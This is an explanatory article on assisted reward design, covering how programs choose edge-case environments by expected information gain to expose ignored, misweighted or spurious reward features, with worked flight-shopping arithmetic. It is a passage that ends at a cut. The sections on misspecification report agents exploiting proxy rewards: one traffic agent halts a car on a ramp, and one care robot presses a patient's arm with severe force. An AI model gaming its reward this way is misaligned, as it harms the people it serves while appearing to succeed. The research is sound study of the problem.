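# Generating edge-case environments that expose overlooked reward features

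## Rewards, features and what a designer can overlook

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an agent does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error, and in many of the planners that steer robots, the software searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward. The designer who writes the rule usually tests it in a handful of situations, watches what the agent does, and changes the numbers until the behaviour looks right. The agent may later meet a situation unlike any of these and do something the designer never wanted, because the rule ignores a consideration that did not matter in the test situations.

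Assisted reward design exposes that failure during development, when it does little harm. A program keeps several candidate rewards, all of which fit what the designer has written so far, and looks for new situations in which they would lead to different behaviour. The designer sees those situations and revises the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) named the method and tried it on a simulated car. It built on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which proposed that a machine should treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and should interpret it in light of the situations in which the designer checked it.

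### Terms

An environment is a situation the agent may face, including its layout, dynamics and starting state but not a reward. Formally, it is a Markov decision process (a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action) without the reward. In He and Dragan's driving task, one environment is a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones in particular places, and moving a cone creates a different environment. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions that results when the agent acts. For the car, this is ten time steps of position, heading, speed and steering.

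A feature is a measurable property of behaviour. The simulated car has six: how far its speed strays from a target, how hard it steers and accelerates, how far it is from the centre of the lane it should be in, how close it comes to other cars, how close it comes to obstacles, and how far it goes outside the fence. Collect the features of a trajectory in a list φ(ξ), give each one a weight, and add up:

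r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

This is a linear reward. A negative weight is a penalty, and the ratios between weights determine the trade-offs, such as how hard the car should brake to keep another half-metre away from a cone. Language models now write many reward functions as short programs, and most of these are still weighted sums, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods.

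The proxy reward is the one the designer has written. The true reward, which nobody has written down, is the one that would produce the behaviour the designer wants in every environment. He and Dragan assume that it exists, and in simulated experiments researchers fix one so that they can measure results against it. This is a strong assumption, because if the list of features lacks something important, there may be no choice of weights that works in every environment.

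Regret puts a number on the gap between the two. Write w* for the true weights and w̃ for the proxy weights. In a given environment, take the best trajectory under the true reward, take the trajectory the agent picks when it maximises the proxy, and compare their true rewards:

regret = w* · φ(ξ under w*) − w* · φ(ξ under w̃)

Zero regret means that the behaviour is as good as it could be in that environment, even if the weights don't match the true ones. He and Dragan divide regret by the difference between the best and worst true reward available, because this difference is larger in some environments than in others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) averages regret over environments not used for teaching.

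### The flight-shopping assistant

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how a designer can act sensibly and still overlook something. Alice wants a program to buy her plane tickets. She likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a "red-eye", a flight with an overnight leg. In dollars, her true weights are −1 on price, −5 on each layover and −3 on a red-eye.

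Alice first gives price a weight of −1 and leaves every other feature at zero. The assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover, although she would prefer the $7 nonstop flight that is also available. She sees what went wrong, gives stops a weight of −5, and tries again. The assistant now picks the $7 flight, and Alice thinks she is done. She hasn't thought about red-eye flights, because the assistant has never wrongly picked one. Their weight is still zero, so the next time she needs a ticket, the assistant buys a cheap red-eye that she doesn't want.

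Suppose that the next search offers two nonstop flights, a red-eye for $5 and a daytime flight for $7. The proxy gives them −5 and −7, so the assistant buys the red-eye. Alice's true reward gives them −8 and −7, so the purchase leaves her worse off by the equivalent of $1, a regret of 1. If the red-eye cost $3 instead, the assistant would still buy it, but so would Alice, and nothing would look wrong. If the red-eye cost more than the daytime flight, the assistant would not buy it. The missing penalty therefore leads to a wrong purchase only in a narrow range, when the red-eye is cheaper by less than $3. A search in that range is an edge case, an environment in which the current proxy leads to behaviour the designer does not want.

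### Why good behaviour does not close the gap

An agent with a linear reward prefers trajectory A to trajectory B when w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) is positive. If A and B match on some feature, that feature's weight is multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the choice. When the designer approves of the agent's choice, she establishes one such inequality for each alternative the environment offered. Usually a whole region of weights satisfies all of these inequalities, and every reward in that region is a candidate.

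In Alice's first search, if the $6 flight has one stop, any stop penalty above $1 makes the assistant choose the $7 nonstop. Alice set the penalty to 5, but the test would have looked just as good with 2 or 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine should treat two rewards as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in the environment the designer checked, whichever one she wrote down.

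Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave more than one reward that fits it, if a second environment offers trajectories that differ in ways the first does not allow. They illustrate this with two small grids of white and grey cells. The colours carry the same rewards in both grids, and only the layout and the position of the end point differ. Every reward that fits the best behaviour in the second grid also fits the best behaviour in the first, but the reverse is false, so a designer who worked only in the first grid could settle on a reward that fails in the second.

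Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every weight doesn't change any choice. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this representational ambiguity as superficial and distinguishes it from experimental ambiguity, which exists only because the observer has seen too few environments. Alice's red-eye problem is experimental, so the right extra search would remove it.

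### Three kinds of fault

Leaving a feature out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Besides red-eye flights, the standard example is lava: a designer writes a reward for a mobile robot with grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later drives through lava, which she never thought to penalise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced this example, test one version of the mistake in which the designer's reward ignores an existing lava indicator and another in which no such indicator exists. The difference matters for any program that proposes environments. Alice's assistant already records whether a flight is a red-eye, so a program can consider rewards that penalise red-eyes and look for flights on which those rewards differ. If no feature records lava, a program that varies only the weights on existing features has nothing to direct it towards lava. It may still propose an environment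 containing lava by chance, and the designer can then add the feature, which He and Dragan's method allows.

A designer can also include the right features but give them the wrong weights. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies across four simulators (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained agents of different sizes on them. Four of the proxies had this fault. Of these, only a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too lightly led to lower true reward with larger agents, though longer training on the Atari proxy, which gave smooth movement too little weight, was eventually harmful too. By contrast, a pandemic reward that ignored political cost altogether did make the agents misbehave. A wrong weight can stay harmless for a long time, and is harder to find by accident, because it changes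 behaviour only where two considerations are so closely balanced that the error changes the choice.

The remaining fault is the spurious feature, which accompanies good behaviour in the observed data but is not part of what the designer wants. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. A person compares pairs of attempts, and a reward model, a neural network that learns a reward from human judgements, is fitted to the answers. In every pair, the large box is red and the small one is blue. If "large" and "red" are each coded as 1, the preferred attempt scores 1 higher on both features, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. A reward based only on redness therefore fits the data perfectly, as does one based only on size. More pairs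 of large red and small blue boxes would not distinguish the two rewards, but a large blue box paired with a small red one would, because the redness reward would wrongly favour the small box.

A stronger agent can also break the link between a proxy and the intended goal, even when the environment stays the same. In one of the traffic simulations of Pan and colleagues, the proxy was average speed, a stand-in for short commutes. Smaller agents let their car merge onto the highway. Larger agents stopped it on the ramp, which kept average speed high because the highway traffic could keep moving fast, but left the passengers in the stopped car stuck. A proxy that passed its tests with one agent may therefore need new tests with the next.

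### The ordinary design loop

He and Dragan describe how designers find such faults without assistance. The designer starts with a small set of environments, M₀, and writes a reward w̃₀ that works in all of them. She tests it until a new environment M′ brings out bad behaviour. She then adds M′ to the set, so that M₁ = M₀ ∪ {M′}, writes a reward w̃₁ that works in the larger set, and repeats the process, sometimes even after deployment. At every stage the agent treats the latest reward as the true one.

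Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by this general kind of trial and error. In the same work, 30 experts wrote rewards for an agent that must find food and water in a small grid, and 53% wrote one whose optimal behaviour departed from the task. These errors came from how the experts scored situations rather than from unfamiliar environments. The experts tended to score each situation on its own merits, while the learning algorithm adds up the scores over time.

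Language models now often run the reward design loop. The model proposes several reward programs, a learning algorithm trains an agent on each, a score or a second model rates the results, and the first model revises the most promising program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that rewards from this process can score highly and still produce unwanted behaviour. In a simulator of robotic care, an agent learned to scratch a patient's itch and did well on the standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see on video, and human ratings of whether the task had succeeded correlated only weakly with the score in that simulator (0.36, against 0.78 on simpler manipulation tasks). The raters were just two of the researchers, but it is still clear that a new environment helps only if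 whoever inspects the behaviour can see what is wrong with it.

The unassisted loop relies on passive data collection, which means testing or learning on environments as they happen to arrive, or on a random draw, without choosing them for what they would reveal. A fleet of cars that logs its ordinary driving collects data passively, and so does an engineer who samples test scenes at random. Passive collection can easily miss rare faults. He and Dragan's toy highway has about 274,000 distinct development environments, and if a fault appears in one environment out of a thousand, a hundred random tests have less than a 10% chance of hitting it. But passively collected environments turn up about as often as they do in use, so the common failures tend to appear first. A program that searches for disagreement between candidate rewards may spend the designer's time on scenes that would never occur.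 He and Dragan concede that their generator did not exclude scenes in which other cars run into obstacles.

Mindermann and colleagues have the designer choose between rewards in a fixed training environment, and they acknowledge that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature that environment lacks. They suggested designing environments as a remedy. The question here is whether, for the same amount of a designer's effort, proposing environments uncovers ignored, misweighted and spurious features earlier than passive collection does. He and Dragan hope for two benefits. One is reaching a good reward sooner, in cases where the designer would have reached it before deployment anyway. The other is finding failures that she would otherwise have met only after deployment. This second benefit is much harder to demonstrate, because outside a simulation nobody has the true reward to check against.

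## How a system picks the next environment to show the designer

After her two searches, Alice has a proxy that works, but many other rewards would have worked just as well. She would learn nothing from another search in which all of those rewards lead to the same flight. A program that proposes searches therefore needs a record of which rewards are still plausible, and a way to score a search Alice hasn't seen by how well it would separate them. He and Dragan took the record from inverse reward design and the scoring rule from active learning, the part of machine learning that deals with choosing which question to ask next.

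### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a particular proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the environment she is designing for. Let φ(w̃, M) be the features of the trajectory that the agent follows in environment M when it maximises the proxy w̃. The assumption then becomes a probability:

P(w̃ | w*, M) = exp(β w* · φ(w̃, M)) / Z(w*, M)

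This formula depends on the proxy's weights only through the behaviour they cause. If the weight on red-eyes made no difference in the searches Alice tested, her setting it to zero is no evidence that she doesn't mind red-eyes.

The constant β describes how careful the designer is. With rewards in dollars and β = 1, a proxy that leaves Alice $1 worse off is about 2.7 times less likely than one that buys the best flight, and one that leaves her $5 worse off is about 150 times less likely. At β = 0 she writes proxies at random, and as β grows she almost never makes a mistake that leaves her much worse off. Because β multiplies the reward, its meaning depends on the units, and prices in cents would need a β a hundred times smaller. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also roughly interpret β as a number of demonstrations. The robot works out what the proxy would make it do, then learns as if the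 designer had shown it that behaviour β times.

Nobody knows a real designer's β. He and Dragan set it to 1 when they infer the true reward, but their simulated designer chose her proxy rewards with a β of 0.1 divided by the number of environments she was designing for. She was therefore at least ten times noisier than they assumed in the inference. Setting β too high makes the inference overconfident, because it treats the designer's mistakes as deliberate choices.

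Z is the normalising constant. It sums exp(β w* · φ(v, M)) over every proxy v that the designer could have written, so that the probabilities add up to one. Without Z, a candidate reward that gives 100 points for buying any flight would look overwhelmingly likely whatever Alice wrote, because every purchase scores well under it. Dividing by Z cancels the 100 points, since every other proxy would have earned them too, and leaves only how much better the chosen proxy did than the alternatives.

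Bayes' rule turns the formula around, from the probability of a proxy given the true reward to the probability of a true reward given the proxy:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ(w̃, M)) / Z(w, M)

P(w) is the prior, the program's belief before it has seen any proxy. He and Dragan start with a uniform one.

Z is hard to compute because, with continuous weights, it is an integral over infinitely many proxies, and evaluating each one requires solving a planning problem to find out what the agent would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the integral with a random sample of proxies, and found that it helped to include the candidate w itself in the sample. This requires planning again for every candidate the inference considers. He and Dragan also include the candidate, but avoid this extra planning by pairing it with the features of the written proxy's trajectory, which they already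 have.

The model has two weaknesses, both acknowledged by its inventors. First, it treats a designer's errors as independent. The experts whom Booth and colleagues studied habitually scored each situation on its own merits, and a shared habit pushes every proxy in the same wrong direction. Second, the prior must give some weight to a reward close to the true one, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

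In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the resulting belief to make a robot cautious. It chose trajectories that did well under the worst of several sampled rewards, so it avoided lava that its designer had never mentioned. The same caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing this. In He and Dragan's method, the environment shown to the designer serves as such a question.

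### The loop

He and Dragan describe the program's task as a decision problem. The program adds an environment to the set the designer has seen, then observes the designer's revised proxy, while the true reward stays hidden. It aims to choose the sequence of environments that lets the agent, planning with the program's belief, collect the most true reward once deployed.

Nobody can compute that goal directly, because the deployment environments are unknown during development. He and Dragan substitute a simpler one, which is to identify the true reward. An agent that knew it exactly would have zero regret everywhere. They also have the program look only one environment ahead, although planning several rounds at once could do better. This gives the following loop:

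1. The designer writes a proxy for the environments she has seen so far.
2. The program updates its belief, which it stores as 500 samples, each a full list of weights.
3. It draws 64 candidate environments uniformly at random from the development set.
4. For each candidate, it plans one trajectory per sample and computes how much it expects to learn from the designer's next proxy.
5. It shows the designer the candidate with the highest expected gain.
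6. She looks at what her current proxy does there and revises it, and the loop returns to step 2.

The update in step 2 is a particle filter, a standard way to track a belief using a set of samples. The program gives each sample a weight equal to the probability that a designer with that true reward would have written the proxy it just received. It then draws a new set of 500 from these samples, choosing those with higher weights more often, so rewards that make the proxy likely end up with many copies and those that make it unlikely tend to disappear. Resampling only copies existing samples, so this step alone can't produce a reward that no sample was close to.

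Step 3 limits what the method can find. If a fault shows up in one environment out of a thousand, 64 random draws have only about a 6% chance of including such an environment. A designer who tests one random environment per round would have a 0.1% chance, so the program searches far more widely for the same attention from her. But after the nine rounds that He and Dragan ran in simulation, there would still be a slightly better than even chance that no such environment had come up.

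*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random batch with a guided search. The program samples possible rewards from its belief distribution, keeps a few that differ strongly from one another, and plans a trajectory for each. It computes the information gain for every pair of trajectories and uses the highest as the environment's score. Bayesian optimisation then fits a statistical model to the scores so far and next tries an environment where the model predicts a high score or is very uncertain. For a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, the search moves the objects around, using a neural network to compress each layout into 20 numbers so that the search is manageable. The person then says which trajectory in the best pair she prefers, which is easier than rewriting a reward but conveys at most one bit of information.

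### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For a belief that gives probability p to each candidate reward, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, in bits. A belief split evenly between two rewards has an entropy of 1 bit, and a belief that is certain has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an environment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the designer's answer, where the average runs over the answers she might give:

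gain(M) = H(belief now) − average of H(belief after the answer in M)

Mindermann and colleagues use an equivalent form that is often easier to reason with:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the true reward)

The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the designer will answer. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if the true reward were known, because designers' answers are noisy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier rule that leaves out this subtraction and scores a question only by how unpredictable the person's actions are. In a small grid with a "jail" cell that the agent cannot leave, all actions in the cell are equally good, so the person picks among them at random. The rule scores this randomness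 as if it were informative, so a program using it can keep asking about the jail forever.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two candidate rewards for Alice. Candidate A penalises only price, with a weight of −1 per dollar. Candidate B adds a penalty of 3 for a red-eye. The program assigns them equal probability, and β is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the example lets Alice write only A or B as her proxy. The program has four possible searches to show her, all with nonstop flights.

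| Flights on offer | Proxy A buys | Proxy B buys | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 daytime, $9 daytime | $7 daytime | $7 daytime | 0 bits |
| $6 red-eye, $8 daytime | $6 red-eye | $8 daytime | 0.30 bits |
| $6 red-eye, $20 daytime | $6 red-eye | $6 red-eye | 0 bits |
| $9 red-eye, $8 daytime | $8 daytime | $8 daytime | 0 bits |

If there are only daytime flights, both proxies lead to the same ticket, so Alice is equally likely to write either one, whichever reward is true. The second form of the gain is then 1 bit of uncertainty about her answer minus 1 bit of noise, which is 0 bits.

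The search with the $6 red-eye and the $8 daytime flight separates the two candidates. Proxy A buys the red-eye and proxy B buys the daytime flight. If A is the true reward, the red-eye is worth −6 and the daytime flight −8, so Alice writes A with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or about 0.88. If B is the true reward, the red-eye is worth −9 and the daytime flight −8, so she writes B with probability e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹), or about 0.73. Because the system considers A and B equally likely, it expects her to write B about 43% of the time.

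If she writes B, and so gets the $8 flight, the probability of candidate B rises from 0.5 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86. In a particle filter with 500 samples, roughly 430 would now include the red-eye penalty. If she writes A, the probability of B falls to about 0.23. The remaining entropy is 0.58 bits if she writes B and 0.78 bits if she writes A, for an expected value of 0.70 bits. The program started with 1 bit, so the expected information gain is 0.30 bits.

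The search with the $20 daytime flight includes a red-eye, but the gain is still zero because the daytime flight costs so much more that even someone who dislikes red-eyes would choose the red-eye. For the gain to be positive, the environment must contain the feature and balance it against something else closely enough that the disputed weight decides the outcome. With these two candidates, the gain is positive only in the range where Alice's original proxy buys the wrong ticket, which is when the red-eye is cheaper by less than $3. The gain peaks at about 0.31 bits when the red-eye saves $1.50, falls to about 0.21 bits near either end of the range, and is zero outside it.

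The numbers also depend on how careful the program assumes Alice to be. With β = 5, the search with the $6 and $8 flights is worth 0.97 bits, because her answer leaves little doubt about what she wants. With β = 0.1, it is worth 0.004 bits.

In He and Dragan's real problem, the designer can write any weights for six features, and averaging over all the proxies she might write in all 64 candidate environments would be very slow. Instead, the program draws a reward from its belief and assumes that it is the true reward and that the designer's next proxy will match it exactly. It then updates the belief as if it had received this proxy and measures the entropy that remains. The update still allows for a noisy designer, even though the imagined proxy contains no error. In Alice's case, this shortcut gives 0.32 bits instead of 0.30 and leaves the zeros at zero, so the ranking of the four searches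 doesn't change. He and Dragan report that the shortcut works well in practice, but they don't derive how large its error can get.

Mindermann and colleagues keep the environment fixed and present a similar choice, between a $6 flight and an $8 one, through the rewards they offer Alice. Their program offers her two rewards that both ignore stops but differ on price and red-eyes, so she has to compare flights she wouldn't otherwise have considered.

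### Revising for one environment or for all

The designer can respond to the new environment in two ways. In joint revision, she rewrites the proxy so that it works in every environment she has seen, as designers ordinarily do. In independent revision, she writes a proxy for the new environment alone. The $6 red-eye and the $8 daytime flight are both nonstop, so Alice could leave the weight on stops at zero in an independent revision. In a joint revision, her reward must also still score the nonstop flight highest in her earlier search.

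Independent revision comes from Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. They observed that tuning a reward for many environments at once is frustrating, because correcting the behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. For example, a household robot arm must keep some distance from walls, more from fragile objects, and even more from a person's head. Finding numbers that produce this behavior is easier for one room than for every room. People who worked on one environment at a time finished in about half the time, and the advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features.

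Separate proxies leave the designer with no single reward to deploy, so the program has to combine them. Ratner and colleagues assume that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment. The program can then multiply the probabilities:

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, environment 1) · P(w̃₂ | w, environment 2) · …

The agent plans with the average of the resulting belief. Each proxy may be wrong about features that its environment didn't test, but this does no harm because weights that had no effect in that environment don't affect the belief.

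Joint revision is harder to treat as evidence. He and Dragan compute each new proxy's probability from its behaviour in all the environments so far, then multiply it into a belief that already includes the earlier proxies. They assume each new proxy is independent of the previous ones, but a designer who edits her last version violates this assumption. The program also counts the first environment again in every round, which makes it too certain. In the 2020 workshop version, the program restarts from the prior each time and uses only the latest proxy. This avoids the double counting but discards any information the earlier proxies could have added.

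### Adding a feature midway

Suppose Alice's assistant doesn't record whether a flight is a red-eye. The third search contains one, she sees the mistake, and she adds a red-eye indicator as a feature. Each of the program's 500 samples now lacks a weight for that feature. The program could add a random red-eye weight to each sample, but then the earlier searches would have no influence on the new weight.

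He and Dragan have the program recompute the belief from the start. For each environment in which the designer wrote a proxy, it takes the trajectory that proxy produced and measures it on the longer list of features. It also recomputes the normalising constant over proxies that include the new weight. Then it multiplies the prior by the probability of every proxy received so far and samples from the result with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which can sample from a distribution whose total is unknown. The program must therefore keep every old proxy and environment.

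Recomputing the belief from earlier searches can matter. If none of those searches offered a red-eye, the old proxies leave the new weight undetermined, as they should. But if Alice had once accepted a $5 red-eye when a $7 daytime flight was available, the recomputed belief would count this as evidence that her penalty is below $2. This inference assumes she noticed the overnight leg. If she had overlooked it, which is the problem the method is supposed to solve, the program would wrongly treat her choice as evidence that she didn't mind flying overnight.

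*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends Mindermann and colleagues' questions to features that first appear after deployment. The agent stores the environments it meets in use until it has a batch. The program then picks one set of candidate rewards to ask about, and the person chooses the best of them separately for each environment in the batch, because there may be no single reward that is best in all of them. The agent plans cautiously until the belief about the reward settles. The program chooses questions for what they would reveal, but it doesn't choose the environments, so a feature has to appear in use before the program can ask about it.

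### What a proposal costs

Planning takes most of the time needed to choose an environment. To score a candidate environment, the program predicts what the agent would do there under each sampled reward, which requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward. With 500 sampled rewards and 64 candidate environments, each proposal requires solving 32,000 planning problems. He and Dragan report that one proposal takes 4 minutes on a small rented cloud machine.

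That speed comes from planning 500 trajectories at once, which yields about 158 per second, so the 32,000 problems take just under three and a half minutes. Planning for one environment at a time yields 2.57 trajectories per second, and the same proposal would take about three and a half hours. Planning in bulk is possible here because the simulated car follows simple equations and the planner can compute directly how a small change in steering or acceleration would affect the reward, which many simulators don't allow.

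Proposing an environment takes much more computation when the agent learns by reinforcement learning, because each planning problem becomes a training run. If a run took an hour, one proposal would need 32,000 machine-hours. He and Dragan call the naive combination intractable and leave a better one as an open question. Mindermann and colleagues avoid the problem by planning for every proxy in their pool before the designer starts, but this works only because their environment never changes. Tung and colleagues still list computing time as a limitation of their 2026 method, which runs one search inside another.

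Tracking the belief also takes a lot of computation when the reward is a neural network, because the network has so many weights. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce this computation by tracking the belief only in a small set of directions in which the weights can vary. They update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy readings. The program can then draw as many sampled reward models as it needs without training each one separately, and it scores questions with the same information gain as in Alice's example. However, it chooses among pairs of recorded trajectories rather than creating new environments, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed to plan in each new environment.

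### Why seeking information turns up failures

The scoring rule has no term for failure, but He and Dragan noticed that it tended to choose environments where the most probable reward so far led to bad behaviour. In the workshop version, they describe edge cases as environments in which "the currently probable rewards contradict" one another, which explains most of the effect. An environment scores highly when plausible rewards lead to different behaviour there and the wrong behaviour loses a lot of reward. The current proxy produces only one of those behaviours, so it makes a mistake under some of the plausible rewards. In the search with the $6 and $8 flights, Alice's original proxy buys the red-eye, and under the even belief the chance that this is wrong is one half, compared with zero in a search with only daytime flights.

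This is a tendency, and He and Dragan say they have no formal guarantee. An informative environment can also confirm a proxy. If Alice had already written B and B were right, the same search would still score 0.30 bits and show her a correct purchase.

A more serious limitation is that information gain barely reflects how bad a failure would be. Suppose two candidates disagree about a purchase, and the wrong choice costs $5 under either one. If the candidates are equally likely and β = 1, the gain is about 0.94 bits. If the wrong choice cost $5,000, the gain could rise only to 1 bit, because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. Information gain undervalues unlikely catastrophes even more. If there is a 1% probability that a lava penalty is missing, settling that question can gain at most 0.08 bits, so a question about comfortable braking may easily rank higher.

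The rule can also select questions about differences that don't matter. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that it treats every weight as equally important, even one that affects only a small fraction of trajectories. In their method, the designer chooses a measure of agreement between rewards, such as whether they rank trajectories in the same order, and the program asks the question whose answer should leave the remaining candidates in closest agreement. Ordinary information gain is a special case of their rule. Bajgar and colleagues similarly point out that once one action is known to be worse than another, learning exactly how much worse doesn't change what the agent should do. Their program seeks information about whether each of the agent's current choices is correct, nearly correct or wrong.

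A more direct approach is to look for failures. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes choosing the environment in which the current reward estimate has the highest expected regret, averaged over the belief. A hopeless environment scores close to zero because even an agent with the true reward would do badly there. Unlike information gain, the rule accounts for the severity of a failure, so it would rank the lava ahead of the braking if the lava were harmful enough. But Bajgar and colleagues show that the regret at the highest-regret starting point may come from a choice much further along the route, in which case a demonstration starting nearer to that choice would teach the program more.

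### Why not count broken rules

A simpler method doesn't use a belief. The designer lists things the car must never do, and the program runs the current proxy in many environments and shows her those with the most violations. This method is common in industry, as He and Dragan note. It also takes less computation, since scoring 64 environments requires solving 64 planning problems, compared with 32,000 for information gain.

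The researchers wrote a list of seven driving violations: driving too fast, driving too slowly, accelerating or steering too hard, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road, and entering the wrong lane. They used the list to grade the finished rewards, but not to choose the environments, because breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a car brakes hard for an accident ahead. The list is also incomplete. Tailgating, for example, is usually bad driving but breaks none of the seven rules. Some of the environments that experts rated most strongly as edge cases involved no violation. In several of these, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which requires the designer to decide how close the car may come to hitting something.

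He and Dragan support this with examples but did not test violation counting as a competing way to choose environments, so how much it would miss in practice is unknown. Another reason to expect it to miss overlooked features is that a rule can catch only what its author thought to forbid. A designer who forgot about red-eye flights when she wrote the reward will probably forget them when she writes the rules. Information gain doesn't depend on her thinking of red-eyes as a problem, as long as some feature records them.

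## What theory says about chosen and passively collected environments

Statisticians worked out the idea behind He and Dragan's scoring rule half a century earlier, as a way to choose laboratory experiments. When several theories fit the results so far, the next experiment should be one for which the theories predict different outcomes. Under suitable assumptions, one can calculate how much effort this saves compared with taking experiments as they come. The same mathematics shows which faults the approach can't find.

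### Experiments that separate rival models

A chemist may consider several mechanisms for a reaction, each with its own formula for the yield. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, gave a procedure that calculates, after each experiment, which conditions for the next one would best tell the formulas apart. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, describe the measure this procedure is based on, which is expected information gain with mechanisms in place of rewards. Calculating the gain exactly involved a difficult integral, so Box and Hill maximised an upper bound on it instead.

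Meeter and colleagues also simulated a search for one odd coin among 12. The odd coin lands heads 45% of the time and the others 50%, and the experimenter knows this but not which coin is odd. Tossing stops when the results are 99 times as probable under one answer as under any other. An experimenter who picks a coin at random for each toss needs 24,206 tosses on average, while one who always tosses the coin that currently looks most likely to be odd needs 6,060. With only three coins, the averages are 2,695 and 1,518, so choosing which coin to toss saves more when there are more possibilities to tell apart.

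A computer can also create the test cases. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compared two formulas that predict how good a distorted picture will look to people. Their program alters a distorted picture to make two versions that get the same score from the first formula, but the highest and lowest possible scores from the second. If people can easily tell which version looks better, the first formula is wrong. The program then swaps the roles of the two formulas. Five people judged 200 such pairs, and one formula did better, although both had visible failures.

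Wang and Simoncelli stress that a test like this can falsify a model but can't validate one that survives. Their search can also get stuck before it reaches the most revealing pair. A pair that exposes a flaw in a formula is strong evidence against it, but surviving the search is only weak evidence that a formula, or a reward tested on edge cases, is correct.

They also explain that such a search is worth doing when an environment has many adjustable values. For a grey square on a grey background, two brightness values describe every possible picture, and random sampling covers the possibilities well. With N adjustable values, setting each one to just "high" or "low" gives 2ᴺ combinations. An environment with 20 such values has about a million, far more than a designer can look at.

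*I Am Going MAD* (2020) applies the idea to image classifiers. It searches a large collection of unlabelled images for the ones the classifiers disagree on most. This is practical because running a classifier takes little computation and only the human labels are expensive. Comparing rewards takes far more computation because it requires planning.

### Two calculations

Suppose that a fault appears in one environment in 10,000. The chance of missing it in n random environments is 0.9999ⁿ, so a 95% chance of meeting it at least once requires

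n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 environments.

This assumes that the draws are independent and that the designer recognises the fault when she sees it. A program that could go straight to the environment that reveals the fault would need to show her only that one. It can do this only if the candidate rewards disagree in that environment and the search can find it.

He and Dragan's program, which draws 64 random candidates per round, falls between these extremes. It would need about 470 rounds for a 95% chance that the faulty environment had appeared among its candidates. If it drew 30,000 candidates at once, the designer would still look at only one, but the planning would take about 26 hours at 158 trajectories per second. Choosing from a random batch therefore saves the designer time but takes more computation.

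The other calculation concerns a misweighted feature. Suppose Alice's penalty for a red-eye is between $0 and $16. The program offers her two nonstop flights, a daytime flight and a cheaper red-eye. If she takes a red-eye that saves $8, her penalty is below $8, and otherwise it is above. Each choice halves the range if the program sets the saving at the midpoint, so four choices narrow it from $16 to $1.

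Now suppose the saving is random, anywhere from $0 to $16 with equal probability. Most questions then fall outside the remaining range and don't narrow it. If every penalty is equally likely at the start, the average range after n questions is 32/(n + 2) dollars, which reaches $1 at n = 30. After 30 random questions, the chance that the range is $1 or less is about 59%, and a 95% chance takes about 74 questions. The gap between chosen and random questions widens with the precision required. Eight chosen questions narrow the range to 10 cents or less, while it takes about 318 random ones to bring the average range down to 10 cents.

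These figures favor random questions because every question offers a suitable pair of flights. If only one ordinary search in 20 did, asking the 30 questions would take 600 searches. The figures also favor chosen questions, because the program is given the penalty's range ($0 to $16) and can set any price, and Alice never makes a mistake.

Simple halving can't recover from a wrong answer because it permanently discards half the range after each question. If Alice's penalty is $3, the range left after the four questions contains $3 only about 53% of the time when she chooses between flights with β = 1, and about 99% of the time when β = 5. A program that keeps a probability distribution over possible penalties can recover from a wrong answer by asking again near the same price, but this takes more questions.

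### When the learner controls the environment

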